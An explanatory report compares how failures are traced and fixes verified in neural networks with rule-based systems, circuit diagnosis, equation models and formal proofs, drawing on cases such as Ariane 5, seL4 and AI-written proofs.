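# Tracing and fixing failures in neural networks, compared with rule-based and mathematical models

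## What counts as a root cause and as a verified fix?

In engineering, root cause analysis means finding out why a system failed and what to change so that it does not fail the same way again. It works best when someone designed each part for a stated purpose. For example, a bridge's mathematical model gives the load on every member, and an engineer can read the rules of a rule-based controller one at a time. In both cases, an investigator can compare what a part did with what its designer intended.

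A neural network's behavior comes from training rather than from rules that people write. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, often millions or billions, until the network does well on examples, and no engineer decides what any single number does. Such networks now read medical scans, steer cars and write software. How well older methods of tracing and fixing failures work on them depends partly on what we expect a diagnosis and a repair to achieve, so this section first defines "root cause" and "verified fix".

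### Faults, failures and root causes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions meant to apply to systems ranging from a single logic gate to a computer network with its human operators. A failure is behaviour that departs from what the system should deliver. A fault is the defect that causes it, and can remain in a system for years. A fault is dormant until it puts the system into a wrong internal state, and active once it does. Many wrong internal states never affect the output, so a system can have active faults without failing. Avizienis and colleagues describe a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause", acknowledging that someone has to decide what the cause is.

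A factory example shows the difference between the terms. Taiichi Ohno, who wrote the classic book on Toyota's production system, described a machine that had stopped, and the Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* retells the case as a series of questions. The machine stopped because an overload blew the fuse. The overload occurred because a bearing was short of oil. The bearing was short of oil because the pump delivered too little, and the pump delivered too little because its shaft was worn and rattling. The shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep metal scrap out.

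The failure here is the stopped machine, and the triggering event is the overload. The fuse worked as designed. The worn shaft and the missing strainer are both faults, although the missing strainer did no harm as long as no scrap came near the pump. Only the missing strainer is the root cause, meaning the earliest correctable condition without which the failure would not have happened. Replacing the fuse keeps the machine running only until the next overload, and replacing the pump only delays the next failure for longer.

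The word "correctable" matters in that definition because one can nearly always ask why again. Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026) argues that even this famous chain stops too soon. One could still ask why the pump had no strainer, and the answer might lie with a designer, a purchasing rule or a skipped inspection. NASA's accident investigators have explicit rules for when to stop, which *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk* (French, 2021) lists. They keep asking why until they reach the organisational factors that controlled the system's design and operation, a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct, a condition that was normal, or the end of the data. NASA counts only the organisational factors as root causes. An investigation that ends for lack of data has found only the last known cause.

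### The counterfactual test

An explanation reached by repeatedly asking why is unproven until someone tests each link. To do this, investigators change only the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away. French asks whether the cause came before the effect or coincided with it, whether the effect could have happened without it, and whether it was enough by itself. NASA's investigators then draw the remaining causes as a tree. Each effect sits above the smallest set of conditions that together produce it, so removing any one of them should prevent that effect.

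For Ohno's machine, a fair test compares two machines with new pumps and the same scrap in the oil, one with a strainer and one without. Fitting a strainer to the existing machine would not show whether the missing strainer caused the failure, because the shaft has already worn. The test requires rerunning history with one change, which for physical equipment usually means using a test bench or a calculation. This is much easier with ordinary software, because a programmer can restart the program from the same state with one line altered.

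The test can also miss real causes when two defects are present and either is enough to cause the failure. Removing only one leaves the failure in place, so a careless investigator rules out both. The remedy is to vary the suspected defects in combination, but the work grows quickly with the number of suspects.

### Traceability from requirement to code

Investigators find possible causes sooner when the builders recorded what each part is for. In safety-critical software, this record is called requirements traceability. The best-known version is in DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators apply to aircraft software. Developers start with the requirements for the whole system, then write high-level requirements that define what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, which *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018)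 describes as detailed enough for a programmer to write the code with no further information. Code and tests follow. Each item links back to the one that justifies it and forward to the ones that carry it out. A link can be as simple as a comment above a function giving a requirement's number.

According to NASA's *SWE-052*, the traceability rule in the agency's software handbook, a design element with no code beneath it points to missing or incomplete functionality, and a requirement with no test has not been verified. Code with no design element above it is an "orphan", and the team has to decide whether the program needs it. Aviation is stricter. Orphan code counts as a finding against the applicant even when it works correctly, because such code may do something nobody asked for in a situation nobody tested (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*).

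The links also help after a failure, because an engineer can follow a failed test back to its requirement and from there to the design and code that were supposed to meet it. But the links cannot show that the test, requirement, design or code is right. Aravantinos and Diehl describe a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, useful because it at least makes people think about the justification.

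Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, describe a serious fault that existed despite complete links between requirements. They developed software to keep drones from hitting other aircraft, and linked each high-level requirement to the system requirement above it. They then rewrote the requirements in Alloy, a formal language whose analysis tool searches for situations that violate a stated property. When they checked whether the drone always manoeuvres against a threat when it should, the tool found a counterexample in which the software had identified a threat but no manoeuvre followed.

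They traced the gap to two requirements, one that did not say when a manoeuvre has to start and another that did not say which threat takes priority when there are several. Nobody had written any code yet, so the fault lay in the specification, the statement of correct behaviour against which engineers check everything else. According to Avizienis and colleagues, a system fails either because it departs from its specification or, as in this case, because the specification describes the intended function badly.

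### Three checks on a fix

A change to a system counts as a verified fix when it passes three checks:

1. The original failure no longer occurs under the conditions that produced it.
2. Other failures with the same cause no longer occur either.
3. Everything that worked before still works.

A new fuse in Ohno's machine passes the first check for a while, so passing that check alone is weak evidence of a repair. The fault may only be dormant. Engineers sometimes install a stopgap on purpose. Avizienis and colleagues describe maintenance in stages, in which a workaround or patch isolates the fault before anyone removes it. This is reasonable as long as nobody records the patch as the repair.

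The drone software shows that a repair can pass one of the first two checks and fail the other. Zrelli and colleagues rewrote the two vague requirements so that every detected threat starts a manoeuvre unless a more urgent one overrides it, and they added two further requirements to settle the details. When they ran the same search again, the counterexample was gone. Alloy reported only "Assertion may be valid", because it searches only situations up to a set size. Later they examined the software's architecture with a different tool, the Spin model checker. Spin reported no violations, but it never reached some states, and these pointed to conditions in which a detected threat still led to no manoeuvre command. This was the same kind of failure, now in the architecture rather than the requirements. The team recorded it and revised the model again.

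The third check guards against regressions, cases that the system handled correctly before the change and handles wrongly after it. Avizienis and colleagues call this check nonregression verification and say engineers need it because removing one fault can introduce another. If a programmer changes one requirement, traceability links show which design elements, functions and tests depend on it, so engineers can concentrate their retesting there.

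The first check only requires rerunning the original failure, a single known case. The second and third checks cover related failures and the behaviour that the fix should preserve. These are large sets of cases that nobody has listed in full, and testing every possible input is generally impractical. The evidence for these two checks is therefore either a sample of tests, which leaves some doubt, or a mathematical proof, which requires a specification precise enough for a proof.

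### What a neural network is

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. For a network that labels photographs, the input is the brightness and colour of each pixel, and the output is a score for each possible label. The network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums and passes them on. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the layout of the layers and the connections between them, and write it as ordinary code. The weights determine what the network does with a given picture.

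Training sets the network's weights using training data, here correctly labelled photographs, and a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The training program feeds in some photographs, computes the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. For systems that learn by acting, such as game players, and for chatbots in the later stages of training, the program often adjusts the weights to raise a reward instead.

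Aravantinos and Diehl point out that the finished product contains the architecture and the weights, but not the photographs or the loss function. They regard the weights as stored values more than as code. No individual weight can be traced to a low-level requirement.

The words "failure" and "fault" do not quite fit neural networks. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that nobody can expect a network to pass every test, because people use networks for tasks where perfection is out of reach. If the requirement is that 99 labels in 100 be correct, a single wrong label is a mistake but does not breach the requirement. Humbatova and colleagues define a deep-learning fault as an inadequacy that results from a human mistake in development or training, a definition that *TopoMap* (2025) repeats. By that definition, a network that was developed and trained without human mistakes but still mislabels one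 picture in a hundred would have errors without a fault. Avizienis and colleagues use "fault" more broadly, for whatever defect causes the problem. This sense suits networks better because it applies whether or not anyone made a mistake.

### Three places to look for a cause

When a network gives a wrong answer, an investigator can look for the cause in the training process, in the internal computation, or in the system around the network.

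The training process includes the data, the labels, the loss and the settings of the training run. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists real faults in it, among them wrong labels, the wrong loss function, missing data preparation and a badly chosen learning rate, which is the size of each update to the weights. These faults often occur together. One program on the list, a six-layer network trained on 60,000 images, has four, so correcting any one of them and retraining may well leave it failing, and the counterfactual test can then miss a real cause. Such faults tend to cause unstable training or poor results on new examples, whereas an ordinary program might stop with an error message. For this reason, *Deep4ge* (2026), a dataset of 14,227 training runs with known faults, records measurements after every pass through the training data.

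The internal computation is the set of signals that the trained weights produce in each layer for one particular input, and the way those signals add up to the wrong score. The system around the network includes the camera that supplies the picture, the software that acts on the label, and the people who oversee both.

An invented example shows how one failure can be traced to the training data, the network's internal signals and the conditions in which it runs. A recycling plant uses a network to sort objects on a conveyor belt. The network labels a lithium battery with a torn sleeve as a drink can, and the battery goes into the crusher and catches fire. An investigator finds that nearly all the photographs of batteries in the training data show new ones with intact sleeves. After photographs of torn ones are added, a retrained network labels the picture correctly. A colleague finds a signal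 inside the original network that responds to shiny cylinders and raises the score for "can". Damping that signal, without changing anything else, makes the network answer "battery". The plant's electrician notices that a new lamp over the belt causes glare on bare metal. Under the old lamp, the original network labels the same battery correctly.

All three have passed the counterfactual test, and their findings are correct and compatible. The gap in the photographs led to weights that give too much importance to shininess, those weights produced the misleading signal, and the glare made it strong enough to change the result. The lamp's role was like that of the overload in Ohno's machine. The sorting software also contributed to the fire, though not to the mislabelling, by sending the object to the crusher based on one label, without a second check.

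By the definition above, the gap in the photographs is the root cause of the wrong label because it is the earliest condition, provided that the investigators can correct it. The plant's own engineers probably cannot, because they bought the network ready-made. Under a stopping rule like NASA's, they would stop at the lamp, while the supplier would trace the failure back to the data. The choice of root cause affects how widely the fix works. Changing the lamp corrects the label for this picture but does not help with torn batteries at the next plant with bright lighting. Damping the signal may make the network label some real cans as batteries. New photographs should help with the widest range of cases, but retraining can shift every weight in the network, so the supplier must then retest everything the old network got right.

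## How are failures traced and fixed in rule-based and mathematical models?

Suppose the recycling plant had sorted its belt with hand-written rules instead of a neural network. A torn battery could still end up in the crusher, but if the software logged the rules it applied, investigators could see which ones led to the mistake. Investigators can also check ordinary programs, circuits and equations part by part, which works well unless the description of what a part should do is wrong.

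### Following a wrong conclusion back through the rules

A rule-based system applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Say the plant's sorter has four rules:

1. An object with a bare metal surface and a cylindrical outline is a metal cylinder.
2. A metal cylinder that weighs less than 60 grams is a drink can.
3. Drink cans go to the crusher.
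4. A metal cylinder that is not a drink can is a food tin, and goes to the shredder.

A 45-gram battery with a torn sleeve goes to the crusher by mistake. The investigator looks up the action in the log and finds that rule 3 produced it. Rule 3's only condition is that the object is a drink can. That was false, so the error came from an earlier step. Rule 2 had labeled the battery a drink can because it was a metal cylinder and weighed less than 60 grams. Both conditions were true. A rule that draws a false conclusion from true conditions is faulty, so the search stops at rule 2. If the scale had misread the weight, the search would have ended at that false input instead.

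When a system fails to reach a conclusion it should have reached, the investigator takes each rule that could have produced that conclusion and finds the condition that did not hold. If there is no such rule, the fault is a missing rule.

An empty can weighs about 15 grams, so an engineer lowers the limit in rule 2 to 30 grams. The battery no longer counts as a drink can, but it now meets the conditions of rule 4 and goes into the shredder. Nobody changed rule 4, which had worked as long as every heavier metal cylinder on the belt was a food tin.

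A single failure can be traced exactly however many rules a system has, but predicting what a repair will do elsewhere gets much harder as rules are added. With four rules, anyone can predict these effects. A thousand rules form 499,500 pairs, and some failures occur only when three or more rules act together. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used in the 1980s to configure computer orders, had thousands of rules. Many systems also rank the rules when several apply at once, so a new rule can change which of the old ones is applied first.

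A trace also does not show the reasons behind the rule it leads to. *Diagnosis using Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, UMBC's course notes on automated diagnosis, distinguishes heuristic diagnosis, which copies the steps experts follow, from diagnosis based on a causal model of the thing that went wrong. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, uses heuristic diagnosis. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, notes that such systems represent the design of whatever they diagnose only weakly, if at all. If MYCIN gave a wrong diagnosis, its trace would lead to a rule of thumb, and a doctor would have to work out why that rule was wrong for the patient.

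### Slices and counterexamples

In an ordinary program, the equivalent of the rule trace is a slice, the set of statements that could have affected a particular value. To build one, a programmer or a tool starts with the variable that has the wrong value, at the line where the error showed up, and finds the statements that last assigned it, then the statements that assigned each variable they used. The slice also includes every condition that decided whether those statements ran. Once no new statements turn up, the programmer can ignore the rest of the program. If an invoice shows the wrong total, the slice includes the code for prices, quantities and discounts but not the code that prints the address.

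A static slice covers every possible run of the program and can be nearly as long as the program. A dynamic slice covers only the run that failed, so it is shorter. Either can miss a fault of omission, because a slice includes only code that was written.

Unlike slicing, which starts from a known failure, a model checker searches for one. The engineer describes the states a system can be in, the steps between them, and a property that must always hold. The tool then explores the states the system can reach. If it finds one that violates the property, it prints the sequence of steps from the starting state to the violation, called a counterexample.

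For a lift, the property might be that the doors never open while the lift moves. In a counterexample, a passenger could press the button to open the doors while the lift is standing still, and the controller checks that it isn't moving. Another passenger's call then starts the motor, and the doors open. Each step looks reasonable alone, but from the full sequence the engineer can see that the controller checked for movement too early and that nothing stopped the motor from starting before the doors opened. The engineer changes the controller to lock the motor before the check, then runs the search again, since a second route to the same violation often turns up, as it did in the drone software that Zrelli and colleagues examined.

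If the tool checks every reachable state and finds no violation, the property holds for the model. Whether it also holds for the lift depends on how well the model matches the lift.

### Working out which part of a circuit is broken

A circuit usually has no log, but engineers can use its design to list the components that may be broken. Reiter's theory starts with a fixed list of components and a description, written in logic, of how each one behaves when it works and how they connect. If the measurements contradict the assumption that every component works, at least one is broken.

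A diagnosis is then a smallest set of components that one has to stop trusting to remove the contradiction. In symbols, with SD for the system description, OBS for the observations and AB(c) for "component c is abnormal", a diagnosis is a minimal set Δ for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a component outside Δ}

is consistent. "Minimal" means that taking any component out of Δ brings the contradiction back.

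Reiter illustrates this with a circuit that Davis introduced and that de Kleer and Williams later analysed. It has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. The inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

| Component | Computes | Correct value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | A × C | 6 | – |
| M2 | B × D | 6 | – |
| M3 | C × E | 6 | – |
| A1 | F = M1 + M2 | 12 | 10 |
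| A2 | G = M2 + M3 | 12 | 12 |

The first step is to find conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be working. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 6 + 6 = 12. But F is 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set.

The correct output G gives another conflict set, {M1, M3, A1, A2}. If M3 and A2 work, M3 outputs 6, and since G is 12, A2's other input must also be 6. That input is M2's output, so M2 must output 6 whether or not it is working correctly. If M1 and A1 also work, F must be 12, which again contradicts the measurement.

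Every conflict set contains at least one broken component. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, meaning sets that share a member with every conflict set and would no longer do so if any member were removed. M1 and A1 are each in both conflict sets, so {M1} and {A1} are diagnoses. M2 is only in the first set, so it must be paired with a member of the second. Pairing it with M1 or A1 would not be minimal, because each is already a diagnosis alone, so the other two diagnoses are {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

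Each diagnosis implies particular values inside the circuit, assuming that all the other components work:

| Diagnosis | M1's output | M2's output | M3's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| {M2, A2} | 6 | 4 | 6 |

A measurement is useful where these values differ. If an engineer probes M1's output and reads 6, that rules out {M1} and leaves the other three. If a second probe on M2's output also reads 6, that rules out both pairs and leaves only the adder A1. Replacing A1 and repeating the original inputs would then test the diagnosis.

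A measurement does not always shorten the list of diagnoses. If the engineer had measured M2's output first and read 5, all four diagnoses would have been ruled out, because each predicted 4 or 6. M2 would have to be broken, since it should give 6. M1 or A1 would also have to be broken to produce F = 10, and M3 or A2 would have to be broken to produce G = 12. That leaves four new diagnoses, each with three broken components.

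Engineers usually prefer the diagnosis with the fewest faults because, as Reiter explains, components normally fail independently. If each fails once in a thousand uses, two particular ones fail together once in a million. This reasoning holds for worn-out hardware but not for design faults, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes.

The method has other limits. *A Final Determination of the Complexity of Current Formulations of Model-Based Diagnosis* shows that the work can grow exponentially in the worst case. Five components have 32 possible subsets, while 50 have over a thousand trillion. The list of components also has to be complete. Reiter acknowledges that the theory cannot handle a bridge fault, where a stray connection joins two wires, because the stray connection is not on the list. Above all, the theory assumes the system description is correct. If a system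 behaves exactly as a wrong description predicts, the only diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that nothing is broken.

### Comparing equations with measurements

Engineers diagnose an equation-based model by looking at its residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. The pattern of the residuals is more informative than any single one. Residuals that are all the same size suggest an instrument with the wrong zero point. If they grow in proportion to the load, a multiplying factor is probably wrong. If they vary with temperature, the model may have left out thermal expansion.

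Consider a short bridge on two supports, with a truck parked in the middle. The standard equation for the sag at midspan is

sag = P × L³ / (48 × E × I),

where P is the truck's weight, L the span, E the stiffness of the steel and I a number that depends on the shape of the beam. The model predicts 2, 4 and 6 millimetres for trucks of 10, 20 and 30 tonnes. The gauges read 2.5, 5 and 7.5 millimetres, so the residuals are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 millimetres, always a quarter of the prediction.

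An obvious explanation is that E × I is 20% lower than the designer assumed. With that change, the model fits all three measurements perfectly. But these tests can't show whether the steel is too soft or the beam too thin, because only the product of E and I appears in the equation. To find out, an engineer has to test a steel sample or measure the beam.

The fitted model could also be wrong. The equation assumes rigid supports, but supports that sink slightly under load would produce the same three readings. To tell the two explanations apart, the engineer parks the 10-tonne truck directly over one support. A soft beam on rigid supports would not sag at midspan. If the supports are sinking, that end of the bridge drops by 1 millimetre and the middle by 0.5. In that case, lowering E × I would have removed every known residual but hidden the real fault. Engineers therefore test a corrected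 model on measurements they did not use to correct it, preferably under different conditions.

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowds. The designers had solved their equations correctly, but the equations left out how people on a swaying deck adjust their steps and so make it sway more. No value of stiffness or mass in those equations would have reproduced this effect. The engineers had to add it before they could work out how many dampers the bridge needed.

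### How a fix is proved again

For software, engineers can sometimes replace testing with proof. They write a specification in a formal language and a proof that the program meets it, then a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Machine checking matters because people make mistakes in proofs on paper. For example, Reiter's paper includes a proof that its search procedure finds every diagnosis, but the procedure as published could miss some.

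After changing the code, engineers rerun the checker on the whole proof. Steps that do not depend on the change still pass. A failed step identifies a fact that the change has put in doubt. The engineers either find a new argument for that fact or discover that it is now false and that the fix has introduced a fault. Once every step passes, the property holds for all inputs that the specification covers. This guarantee is much stronger than what a set of regression tests provides. Researchers have extended the method to some neural networks.

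The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do). Its developers proved that the C code can behave only in ways the specification allows. The proof took about 20 person-years, including about 9 spent on general tools and methods. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, reported that the proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C.

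Student projects and early use had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification exposed another 144, many of them simple slips such as typing errors. However, the guarantee was limited from the start, because the proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct, and it did not cover the code that starts the system.

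The effort of redoing the proof after a change depended more on what the change affected than on its size. When the developers added a call that bundled several existing ones, the code took a day and the proof less than a week. Adding single-use permissions for answering a message altered less than 5% of the code, but it broke facts about permissions that much of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the proofs had passed a million lines by 2022, and they still have to be updated whenever the code changes.

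### Proofs written by AI

Such costs kept formal proof out of most software until language models could write the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google testing project.

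OSS-Fuzz feeds programs huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes, a method called fuzzing. Its existing fuzz tests provided a ready source of specifications. Each test checks that a program does not crash on the inputs tried, and the project turned this into a formal statement that the program does not crash on any input up to a set size. Claude then had to prove each statement. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the size limit as 64 megabytes and the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so, unlike the original seL4 proof, they do not require trust in the compiler for these properties.

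Failed proofs also revealed faults. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. A fuzz test could have run for years without trying such an input. A proof has to cover every input, so it cannot succeed until someone removes the error.

People don't have to read all 180 million lines of proof, which would be impossible, because a proof checker verifies them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. However, a valid proof may not prove the statement that users need. A compression library that never crashes could still return the wrong file. Claude therefore also proved that the compression code in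 the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format. This much stronger result was possible because a precise standard already existed.

Most software has no such standard. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that errors that break the unwritten rules of how a program should work rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Drawing on their work at a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. The evidence supports them, since Claude could prove so much so quickly partly because "does not crash" is easy to state.

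### Ariane 5: a traced fault and a deeper error

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 30 seconds after lift-off. In the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the investigators set out the causes in reverse order:

1. The rocket broke up because it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air.
2. It had turned because the main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
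3. The main computer was reacting to data from the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. Part of that data was really an error report, which the computer treated as flight data.
4. The unit had shut down after a software error. Its backup, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The error occurred when the software converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number, which depended on horizontal velocity, was too large.
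6. The number came from a function that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. It was still running because of a requirement written for Ariane 4.

The tracing in this case was close to ideal. The investigators recovered both units and read the details of the error from the units' memory. They reproduced the failure by running the software in a simulation with the real flight data. They finished their final report within seven weeks of the accident.

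The fault in the code was the unprotected conversion, which resulted from a decision that had once been reasonable. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that the other three either could not get too large or had a wide safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against the path the rocket would fly.

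Reiter's method would have found no fault in the unit if the system description had matched the unit's specification, because the specification required the processor to stop after any error, and it did. The designers had included a backup because they expected random hardware failures, which rarely affect two units at once, whereas a design error affects both.

Better record-keeping would not have been enough either. The Board praised the project's documents as complete and traceable, but it found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the large volume of other documents effectively hid the decision from outside reviewers. A formal proof might not have helped either. To prove that the conversion never overflows, an engineer has to assume an upper limit on horizontal velocity, and the proof would have succeeded with Ariane 4's limit. Its one advantage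 is that the assumption would have been written down, where someone planning the new trajectory could have checked it.

Protecting that one conversion would have prevented a repeat of this exact failure but left the other two variables as they were. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board went further and recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and having sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error. It also recommended including trajectory data in the specifications and tests, and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible before every mission.

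## Why is a trained network harder to diagnose?

An investigator finds a broken multiplier or a faulty sorting rule by comparing what the part did with a description of what it should do. The weights of a neural network come with no such description, which is one of several obstacles to diagnosing a network. Some of these obstacles would remain however good the tools became, and others come from the way engineers train and test networks today.

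### One wrong neuron, three repairs

A neuron is the smallest computing unit in a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. Suppose one neuron in the recycling plant's network helps to detect batteries. Its first input, x1, measures how clearly a picture shows metal terminals, and its second, x2, how clearly it shows a warning label. A positive output counts as evidence for "battery". The neuron computes

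0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2 − 1.0.

For a battery with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the output should be positive, but it is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2. An engineer can correct this by adding 0.3 to the first weight, to the second weight or to the constant. The three repairs give the same answer for this battery and different answers elsewhere:

| Version | Output at (1,1) | Output at (2,0) | Output at (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
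| Original | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| First weight raised to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Second weight raised to 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Constant raised to −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three numbers pass the counterfactual test, since changing any one of them alone removes the failure. Further measurement would not help the engineer choose between them. In Reiter's circuit, a probe on M1 was useful because the reading could be compared with the output M1 should have produced. Here the engineer already knows every number exactly, but there is no correct value to compare each one with.

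Only a specification can determine which of the three repairs is right. If the plant decides that an object with clear terminals and no label is a battery, and that an empty carton with a label and no terminals is not, then the output should be positive at (2,0) and negative at (0,2). Only the first repair does this. Even then, the specification allows more than one set of numbers, because raising the first weight to 0.8 would also fit all three cases.

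### Requirements that stop halfway

Engineers usually cannot write such a specification for each neuron in a real network. They can write a high-level requirement, such as recognising obstacles on city streets, but Aravantinos and Diehl argue that refining it into low-level requirements is generally impossible for the tasks people give to networks. If engineers could divide such a task into precise parts, they could program those parts by hand. They use networks because that approach has failed. In computer vision, networks outperformed decades of hand-engineered designs by learning their own way to divide up the problem.

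If this argument is right, the obstacle lies in the task, and better tools for looking inside networks will not remove it. It also means that some networks avoid part of the problem. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes software that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, with a compact network replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers can check such a network's answers against the algorithm, although the algorithm does not determine what any single weight should be.

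Aravantinos and Diehl propose substitutes for the missing documents. They reason that low-level requirements and the software architecture contain everything a programmer needs to write the code, so the equivalent for a network is everything the training program needs to produce the weights.

| Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
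| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Hand-written code for the architecture, and the weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data |
| Low-level tests | None |

The learning configuration includes the loss function, the learning rate and every other setting that affects training, including the software and hardware versions. It also includes the random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in training, such as the starting weights. The configuration, data and architecture together should be enough to reproduce exactly the same network.

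If the requirement concerns city streets, every picture in the dataset shows a city street, so linking each picture to that requirement justifies nothing. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each picture to one of them. A situation with too many pictures probably needs dividing further, and one with too few may be too narrow.

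They suggest recording the decisions behind the architecture and settings, which engineers find by trial and error. Each version of the network would link to the previous one and to a score showing the improvement. They admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as the first. They also considered having software automatically link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but rejected the idea because a reviewer who looked at both still would not understand the connection.

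The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with it. One reviewer liked the links between versions but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The reviewer is right, but links in conventional software do not prove correctness either. The greater loss is in precision, because tracing a failure leads to a dataset and a training run rather than to a few lines of code, as it would in conventional software.

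### Weights with many jobs

People often work out what undocumented code does by reading it. This is difficult with a network because most behaviours depend on many weights, most of which also contribute to many other behaviours.

Many neurons in large networks respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is called superposition. A network can represent a feature, such as "shiny" or "cylindrical", as a pattern of activity across many neurons. It can have only as many non-overlapping patterns as it has neurons, but it can store far more features if their patterns overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small experimental networks in which this overlap produces neurons that respond to unrelated features.

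The overlap may be part of what makes large networks work well. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in all four families of language models they examined. In their simplified model, interference between features is inversely proportional to the network's width, and the loss falls as interference falls. The real models matched this prediction. Engineers who removed the overlap might therefore have to accept a less capable network or build a much larger one.

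In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people can understand weights one at a time. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A second language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, for example that a word comes straight after a quotation mark. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to work on text that the second model had not seen.

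In two ordinary models, 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights passed reliably. The other weights may not all serve several functions, because a weight with almost no effect by itself is also hard to describe. None of the weights sampled from the second model had a large effect alone, which suggests that its behaviour depends on many weights acting together.

The same test gave much higher figures, 15% and 9.6%, for two models whose training had forced most weights to zero. One of these came from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform a simple task, and these parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. The part that closes a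 string with the right kind of quotation mark had only nine connections.

The weights are tangled partly because of how networks are usually trained, since a different way of training reduces the tangle. But Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser also made it less capable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For now, anyone diagnosing a leading model must work with tangled weights.

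### Changes that spread

Shared weights also make the effects of a change hard to contain. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a principle that applies to inputs, the selection of training data and training settings. For example, if the scale at the recycling plant reads slightly heavy, training fits the network's weights to those readings. Correcting the scale later may make the network's answers worse, even though its input is more accurate.

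Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed copy of each input signal until engineers have checked its replacement, or dividing a task among separate models. But if the system combines the models' answers, improving one model can make the whole system worse. The combination often works because the models make different mistakes, and the improved model's remaining mistakes may be ones the others also make.

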